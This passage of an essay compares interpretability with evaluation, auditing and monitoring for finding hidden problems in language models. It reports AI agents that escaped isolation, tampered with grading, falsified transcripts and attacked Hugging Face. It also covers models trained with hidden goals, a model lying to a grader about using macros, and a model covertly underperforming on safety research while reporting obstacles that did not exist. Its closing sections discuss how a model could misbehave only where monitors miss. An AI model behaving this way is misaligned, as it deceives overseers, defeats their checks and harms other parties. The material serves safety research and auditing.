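Palisade Research's fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control* admits that behavioural research, including Palisade's own, mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal too little about when and why it does. Palisade made AI motives one of its two main research directions for 2026. It planned to vary prompts and environments systematically and to use steering on open-weight models. Any advantage interpretability researchers have in this kind of work may therefore not last long.

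### Why long reasoning defeats the standard tools

Gemini's chain of thought contained its apparent motive in plain words. But many chains of thought run to thousands of tokens, with false starts, repetitions and second thoughts, so a reader can't tell which step mattered. The standard white-box tools don't help much either, because they analyze a single *forward pass*, the run through the model's layers that produces one token, and treat the earlier text as given.

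Google DeepMind illustrates the difficulty with a model that solves a maths problem. The model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait", checks its work for five sentences, decides that something is wrong and picks another approach. After 40 more sentences it states the right answer, checks it for 15 sentences and states it again. Researchers who examine the forward pass that produced the final answer will probably find that the model copied it from a few lines above. If they go back to where the answer first appears, they may find that it came from the last two lines of working. But the hard part may have been choosing the second approach or noticing that the first had failed, which happened dozens of sentences earlier.

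A model can also do far more sequential computation over a chain of thought than in a single forward pass. With about 50 layers, it can do about 100 sequential steps in one pass and about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Tools that trace an output back through the layers rely on the fact that a later layer can't influence an earlier one within a pass. This doesn't hold across tokens, because the later layer affects which token the model writes, and the earlier layer processes that token on the next pass.

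The model also picks each token partly at random. Many tools measure how a tiny change in one number would change the output, and they can't trace that change through a random choice between tokens. Researchers can edit the text by hand instead, but if they change a sentence and keep everything after it, the model has to continue from reasoning it would never have written. If they let the model rewrite everything after the change, it may go in an entirely new direction, and a single new chain of thought is hard to compare with the old one.

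### Measuring one sentence by resampling

Examining a hundred new continuations is much more informative than examining one. The team supervised two projects built on this idea. *Thought Anchors* treats a chain of thought as a network in which each sentence depends on earlier ones, and tests the connections by intervening on them. *Thought Branches* keeps the first part of a chain of thought, has the model write the rest many times, and counts how often each final answer occurs.

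The importance of a sentence is then the change it makes to the probability of an outcome:

importance = P(outcome | text up to the end of the sentence) − P(outcome | text up to its start)

In an invented example, a model working on a probability problem writes, "It's easier to count the cases where nobody wins." Researchers cut the chain of thought just after this sentence and let the model finish 100 times, and it reaches the correct answer in 82 runs. When they cut just before the sentence instead, the model reaches the correct answer in 35 of 100 runs. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two rates, 0.82 − 0.35 = 0.47. The margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the sentence clearly matters, although its exact importance is uncertain.

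That figure may be too low, because the model can have the same idea again when the researchers cut before the sentence. Suppose it does so in 20 of the 100 runs and gets the right answer in 16 of those. Of the other 80 runs, only 19 succeed, or about 24%. Compared with those 80, the idea raises the success rate by 58 percentage points instead of 47. A sentence that the model would nearly always write again can score close to zero even if the solution depends on it, so researchers need to look at what the new continuations contain.

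The same arithmetic works for the probability that a model will misbehave, for example by disabling a shutdown script. If the probability jumps after the model writes that the notice may be the real puzzle, that thought probably contributed to the action. If the probability was already high before the model had written any reasons, the reasons are probably an afterthought. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell these cases apart.

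Resampling takes a lot of computing. Measuring all of the about 116 sentences in the maths example, with 100 runs from every cut, would take nearly 12,000 continuations. Resampling also reveals only which piece of text made the difference. To learn how the model came up with that text, researchers still have to examine the forward passes, but they know which ones to examine. The method needs no weights or activations, but it does need the original chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. Outsiders therefore can't use it when they can't see a model's chain of thought, as Palisade couldn't with o3.

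### Investigating real incidents

In 2026 researchers also had to explain attacks on real targets. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model often attacked even where it acknowledged that its targets were real. A belief that the targets weren't real can therefore be only part of the cause.

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident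 and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR, which evaluates AI systems and has no interpretability team, ran the outside inquiry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and joined as a contractor. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. They also ran experiments using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and took no payment.

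Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have just handed in their flags. Instead they organised large projects to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify their transcripts or interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects.

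The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they recognised that the attack was out of scope. They joined it anyway and put a lot of work into hiding how they had obtained their flags, so neither "scheming" nor "confused" describes their behaviour well. At least one agent called what another agent was doing malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage that readers of *Brief independent investigation* picked out on LessWrong. Fixing the impossible tasks would remove the reason for this particular cheating, but OpenAI would still have models that are willing to attack another company for a better score.

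The inquiry also shows the problems with relying on text. There was far too much of it to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automatic classifier distinguished attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter the logs so poorly that they merged the two categories. Some of the communication from the agents under investigation was missing from the data. Worse, those agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found such falsified passages, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked.

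At first they misread some things, such as the recurring word PHASEONE, which they took for a stage of some large project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had taken on the job of coordinating the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

It is still unclear mainly how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a scope that left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents were trying to achieve, but not which part of their training made them so willing to cheat together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need to do to find out. They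 would need to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar events. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI controlled every form of access on that list. It could redact any non-public information, and it let the report quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning verbatim. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. On LessWrong, one reader objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National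 Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash.

METR's inquiry counts against the claim that deep investigations belong to interpretability researchers. Evaluators took a confusing incident, found a motive that differed from the obvious one, and reported the weaknesses of their own evidence with some care. They used the same methods as DeepMind's shutdown study, reading and experiment, on a much larger scale. An interpretability team inside OpenAI could probably have used the models' activations as well, but it could not have offered an outside opinion, which is valuable after an incident like this. But such inquiries take METR's staff away from measuring what new models can do.

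The case was also unusually favourable to people who work with text, because the agents wrote tens of thousands of messages to each other and reasoned at length about what they were doing. If a single model had done the same thing without writing down its reasons, Wijk and colleagues would have had little more than a record of its actions. An investigator who could also search the model's activations for representations of cheating or of being tested would then have much more to contribute. Such cases will probably become more common as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

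The volume of material is a problem for every kind of investigator. Google DeepMind proposes to build AI agents that examine flagged behaviour by changing the prompt, rerunning the model and applying interpretability tools. These agents would cost too much to use on everything, but less than people. METR's experience suggests that the agents' conclusions will need to be checked for a while yet by people who know how a plausible explanation can be wrong.

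## Discovering problems nobody had thought to look for

Investigations start from a known incident, and probes are trained to detect a chosen property, so neither helps with a problem that nobody suspects. Suppose a developer worries that its model flatters people and trains a probe to detect flattery. If the model instead gives worse medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes, the probe won't find the problem, because nobody thought to check whether spelling affects the advice.

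*Unsupervised discovery* means using tools that suggest hypotheses without researchers specifying what to look for. One example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. Researchers still have to test these hypotheses like any others.

### How a sparse autoencoder suggests a hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a model's activations alone, so some may represent concepts that no researcher would have listed. A researcher can run the model on some texts, see which directions are active, and look for any that seem out of place. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders to study why models invent facts, and found directions that track whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing a text names.

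They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each direction they then calculated a score:

separation = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

Suppose a direction is active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones. Its score for players is the difference, 0.7. If it scores 0.6 for films, 0.65 for songs and 0.5 for cities, its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.5. Ranking directions this way favours those that work for every kind of entity. The top-ranked direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a non-existent film called "20 Angry Men". Reversing the subtraction produced a matching direction for known entities, which was active on Michael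 Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

The autoencoder contributed less than the word "discovery" suggests, because the researchers had already sorted the entities into known and unknown and could have trained an ordinary probe on those labels. But they could not easily have guessed that one direction would cover athletes, songs and cities. They also found this direction with autoencoders trained on the model before chat training, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism to control when the model declines to answer.

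### The hidden-goal experiment

In the best-known test of discovery, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal, then asked teams who knew nothing about the goal to find out what was wrong (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The goal was to please the *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later reused the model with this goal, describes the two stages of its training. In the first, the developers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and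 disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second, they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on preferences they had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams had up to three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. The first three all identified the goal, the fastest in about 90 minutes, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the goal, and searches of the training data.

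The teams that had the weights also had the training data, which included synthetic documents that openly described the goal, so their success is not clear evidence for white-box methods. Trenton Bricken and colleagues separated these two advantages in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), where AI agents took the place of the human teams. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the synthetic documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search for text that revealed the goal.

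In later tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the data from the first stage, and the agents often found the Oxford documents almost immediately just by searching for "reward model". Agents that also had the second-stage data did worse, because they expected the fault to be in that data and mostly looked there. A developer auditing a real model can't count on finding a document that explains the problem, because the relevant data may be very rare or the goal may have emerged without any text that describes it.

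Text-only methods had also made some progress on the same model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that prefill attacks, which supply the opening words of the model's response, recovered partial hints of the goal.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder leaves people to guess what each direction stands for. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published in May 2026 write a description in English instead. Each consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model that researchers want to study. Training repeats the following steps:

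1. The researchers run the original model on a text and save one activation, h, from a chosen layer.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to a few hundred words.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser write descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

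The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a token, so at first it would write nonsense. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text that breaks off partway and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

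They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

If the first distance is 0.15 and the second is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone bring the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

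The score depends only on reconstruction, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. For example, the order of the paragraphs could carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

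### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user had mentioned vodka, but this didn't seem to be why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model appeared to strongly represent the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

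This is a convincing case of discovery, because nobody would have trained a probe for "the user is secretly Russian", and the training data independently confirmed the explanation. An evaluator could have noticed the strange answers and perhaps guessed the cause, but the descriptions made the cause much easier to guess.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception about the tool's output. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how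 much each sparse autoencoder direction contributed to an output. The graph showed that both numbers had influenced the answer, but the precomputed one had more influence.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of the model's unspoken evaluation awareness in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The rate on real conversations was below 1%. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, as it should if the descriptions track the model's suspicion. The percentages themselves are less meaningful, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample and because, on a blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model openly stated it.

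The descriptions helped researchers interpret a training transcript from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Someone reading the script could have noticed that the line was false, but could not have seen the apparent motive.

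### When the description is invented

Natural language autoencoders often include made-up details in their descriptions of a model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers can catch this kind of error by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way, and those claims may well be just as unreliable. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible thought from a few clues and describe something that was never in the activation.

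Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's statements about a prompt's general theme were right more often than the names or quotations it gave. For a text on Korean history, for example, it correctly identified the subject but named a source the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and try to confirm anything important by another method. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more of the same training probably won't fix the problem.

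Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed the rest of the description to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, but it showed that the description had picked up something that affected the rhyme.

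The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In longer transcripts, researchers have to choose which passages to examine, which again requires some idea of where the problem might be.

### The autoencoder as an auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-goal test with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a competing sparse autoencoder only on general text, without the Oxford documents. Agents that had the natural language autoencoder but could not search the training data identified the goal in 12–15% of runs. Anthropic reports that agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

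In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had directions for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. The natural language autoencoder helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find more of the habits.

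A success rate of 12–15% is still low, and the researchers had some help that a real auditor would not. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a direction for reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to spend considerable compute trying several layers, without knowing whether any of them would reveal the problem.

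### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also find surprises by comparing two versions of a model and studying only what changed, a method called *model diffing*. This can greatly narrow the search, because most of a model's knowledge was there before the last round of training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, uses a very simple version. The researchers ran a model on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

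δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The researchers then added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats responded with "cozy cat coffee". Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

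Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning. The fine-tuning examples all shared a theme, so the models apparently learned to represent it constantly, even on irrelevant text. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data removed most of the effect. Many model organisms are made by this kind of narrow fine-tuning, so white-box tools may perform better on them than on a commercial model whose problem developed over months of varied training.

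Researchers are trying to make such comparisons more widely usable. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next tokens, which can reveal changes too small to show up in the text they write. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends comparison of internals to models with different architectures, such as a developer's new model and an older one built differently.

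Some comparisons need only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of finding differences between pairs of models from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers and grouped the recurring ones. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read the answers, and the researchers looked for directions that were more active on one model's answers than on the other's. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. Both showed that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language model described this as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder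 method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

Both methods missed the hidden problem in another model, which researchers had trained to assume its users were women. The assumption never appeared openly in the answers to those 1,000 prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed it, though they did not test this.

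### Reading training transcripts

Developers can keep transcripts of what a model writes as it attempts huge numbers of tasks during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's team found strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro, including evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion, by having language models search such transcripts. The team recommends using them because any behaviour that reinforcement learning strengthened in the final model probably appeared in some of them. The transcripts may already contain a situation that brings the behaviour out, which evaluators who test only the finished model would have to think of themselves.

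This kind of discovery requires access to training records, which companies rarely share, but not to activations. It can find only problems that appear in what the model wrote and that the language model doing the search flags as strange.

Conversations with a finished model can also reveal unexpected behaviour. One of the agents that Bricken and colleagues built held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. It also encountered the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, a tendency of some long conversations to drift towards mystical themes, which few people would have thought to test for.

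### White-box and black-box tools compared

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports the tests behind DeepMind's change of view on black-box methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was the user's gender in one setting, an encoded instruction in another, and a single word in a third. A small AI auditor tried to guess the secret using various tools. Openings such as "My secret is:" led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for gender and for the instruction. Sparse autoencoders and other white-box tools also helped, but less. Hardly anything worked for the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly, partly because the training had suppressed that word so strongly.

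White-box tools can miss a secret because a model can refuse to reveal it when its activations may not contain it. Writing the start of the model's response forces the model to continue from there, and the secret is often the most likely continuation.

But these are only partly tests of discovery, because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which made it easier to choose an opening to plant. In the gender setting, the auditor only had to choose between two answers. Kempf and colleagues used a model with the same kind of hidden assumption, but their methods found nothing without that clue.

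*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, since the researchers chose the topics in advance, but its models are more realistic. They are Chinese models that developers had trained to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The most reliable ways to get more accurate answers were dropping the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data. Asking the censored model to judge its own responses detected false answers almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes were similarly accurate and took less computation.

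*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of discovery tools. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses.

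With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied fragments of text, which the target continued without the chat format. The gain depended on the second model. Agents that had to write their own fragments did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of runs they never tried writing any. Steering the target models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

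| Test | What the auditor knew in advance | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues, gender and encoded instruction | The kind of secret | Over 90% with planted openings | Better than no tool, worse than planted openings |
| *AuditBench*, documents and weaker training against confession | That there was a hidden behaviour | 40.2% with chat, 86.6% with the best tool | 46.9% on average |
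| *AuditBench*, conversations and stronger training against confession | That there was a hidden behaviour | No tool more than 2.1 points better than chat | 3.8 points worse than chat on average |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, hidden goal without training data | That the model was misaligned | Under 3% | 12–15% with natural language autoencoders |
| Minder and colleagues, narrow fine-tuning | That someone had fine-tuned the model | Chat agents as the baseline | More than twice as good on the general purpose |

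The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models, agents and standards of success differ. *AuditBench* didn't include natural language autoencoders, though it tested a related tool that answers questions about activations. All the models in the table had artificially implanted problems. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make these models easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged in a less concentrated way.

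### When internals add discoveries

When a hidden behaviour shows up readily in a model's writing, an auditor should probably spend money on more varied prompts first. In one version of the *AuditBench* model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and planted openings from a helper model raised it to 15. No white-box tool helped with the models that gave Anthropic's own researchers only praise. The auditing agent found this favouritism by having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic.

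A model's internals are more useful when the text shows a behaviour but not its cause, as with the Russian answers, or when the text leaves out the important fact, as when a model recognises a test without saying so. The text can also be misleading. In a 2025 auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

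A good clue helps only if the investigator recognises it. In *AuditBench*, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed activity on directions for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An experienced interpretability researcher might have followed up the hint better, but so might a red-teamer who had seen many models cheat on code. Nobody has yet compared the two by giving them the same evidence.

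Natural language autoencoders let a red-teamer read an English description of a model's activations without learning how sparse autoencoders work, and Anthropic has released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. But the red-teamer still needs to know which layer to read, whether a striking sentence is likely to be invented, and how to confirm it by steering or with an attribution graph. These are still mostly interpretability researchers' skills, and a team that relies on the descriptions without these skills could easily spend weeks investigating a false description.

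## How interpretability teams differ from other safety groups

Evaluators, trainers and monitoring engineers who took over an interpretability team's work would give up some of their own. The loss would depend on what they now produce and how well their methods produce it.

| Group | What it produces | What it works on | What counts as success | How its methods fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations, probes, steering vectors | Activations, weights, transcripts | An explanation correctly predicts a new experiment | The explanation is plausible but wrong, or covers only part of the cause |
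| Alignment training | A model with changed weights | Training data, environments, rewards | The model behaves well in situations it never met in training | The model learns to earn the reward without learning what the reward was for |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Scores and examples of bad behaviour | A model's responses to prepared situations | The test predicts behaviour in real use | The model recognises the test, or nobody thinks of the right situation |
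| Output monitoring | Alarms | What a model writes and does | Few misses and a bearable number of false alarms | The text contains no sign of the problem |
| Misuse robustness | Classifiers and refusals | Users' requests and the model's answers | Attackers fail and ordinary users notice nothing | A new jailbreak works, or the classifier blocks harmless requests |
| Outside evaluation | Public judgements about risk | Whatever the company shares | Readers can rely on the judgement without trusting the company | The company withholds the evidence that matters |

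### How each group knows whether it has succeeded

The misuse team has the clearest measure of success, because real attackers exist and a successful attack is easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal of finding jailbreaks against its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of bug bounty participants it pays for jailbreaks, combined. The company built an automated red-teaming system, compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

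The other half of the team's job is to avoid blocking harmless users, which is going less well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz that keeping misses very low means "significant false positives", even after months of work on the classifiers. Biologists joke about the restrictions, and competitors advertise that their models are more permissive.

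Counting failures on a test is easier than knowing whether the test measures the right thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's advice on this problem from November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test of refusals but doesn't help people who need it. Scores can also change when evaluators switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Anthropic adds that single-prompt tests miss harm that builds up over a conversation, since a model that handles the first message well may respond harmfully by the fifth.

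Teams that monitor outputs can test their monitors on recorded and simulated incidents. OpenAI does this, including with incidents where AI agents try to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Such tests don't help where no monitor is running. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, concedes that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

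Interpretability researchers can rarely check an explanation against a known cause. They can with a model organism, because somebody deliberately created the problem, and occasionally with a real model, as when Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's Russian answers to mistranslated training data. Otherwise they have to judge an explanation by whether its predictions hold up. Google DeepMind considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise". A complete explanation would include everything that influenced the behaviour, and a precise one would show how much each influence mattered. The team therefore looks for uses where an incomplete explanation is enough.

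This weakness matters most in AI control, where the model may be working against its safeguards. Researchers usually estimate how well a safeguard would hold by having a red team play the hostile model. The red team, whether people or another AI, can write the text that such a model would write but can't produce the activations it would have. A probe that performs well in the exercise may therefore still fail against a model that is actually hostile, and nobody can say how often. Interpretability may well make a control scheme safer, but the improvement is hard to quantify.

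Barez and colleagues consider red-teaming and training on human feedback poor protection against a model that deceives its developers, but they think it unclear whether current mechanistic interpretability methods are good enough to provide the missing protection. One of the risks they list is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

### Decorrelated tools

Google DeepMind argues that interpretability is valuable because it supplies *decorrelated tools*, which fail for different reasons from the methods other safety groups use, so even an imperfect interpretability method can be a useful second check.

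Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, the second monitor misses 20% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. If they fail on the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. Real pairs mostly lie somewhere between. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, and a correlation ρ between their misses,

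joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the two text monitors together miss 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%, of dangerous actions. Replacing the second monitor with a probe that misses twice as many dangerous actions (40%), but independently of the first monitor, lowers this to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%. So a developer who already has a good text monitor may gain more from a mediocre probe than from a second good text monitor.

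Using two monitors increases false alarms. If each independently flags 1% of harmless actions by mistake, together they flag about 2%.

A second reader of the model's text would probably have been little help in a 2026 case at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers using Astra for safety research noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors raised no alarm.

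The researchers then gave Astra otherwise matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Comparing scores worked where the monitors had failed because it doesn't require the model to write down a motive, but it didn't reveal the motive either. Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, found no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks ethically dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An interpretability team would have been useful then, although nobody has shown that a probe would have caught the behaviour earlier.

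A probe that reads a model's activations can miss the same misbehaviour as a monitor that reads its text, because researchers often label the probe's training examples by reading transcripts. If the labeller overlooks some misbehaviour, the probe learns to overlook it too. A developer should measure this overlap, for example by running both monitors on 1,000 known cases of misbehaviour. If each misses 200 and about 40 cases escape both, the failures are roughly independent. If nearly 200 escape both, the second monitor catches almost nothing that the first misses.

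The arithmetic also depends on the model not choosing when to misbehave. A model that knew which cases both monitors would miss could misbehave only in those 40. The 4% would then measure how many opportunities it had, and its chance of getting caught would be zero. Decorrelated tools still help because they leave such a model fewer opportunities and make them harder to identify, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee that control researchers would like.

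### What no group can yet rule out

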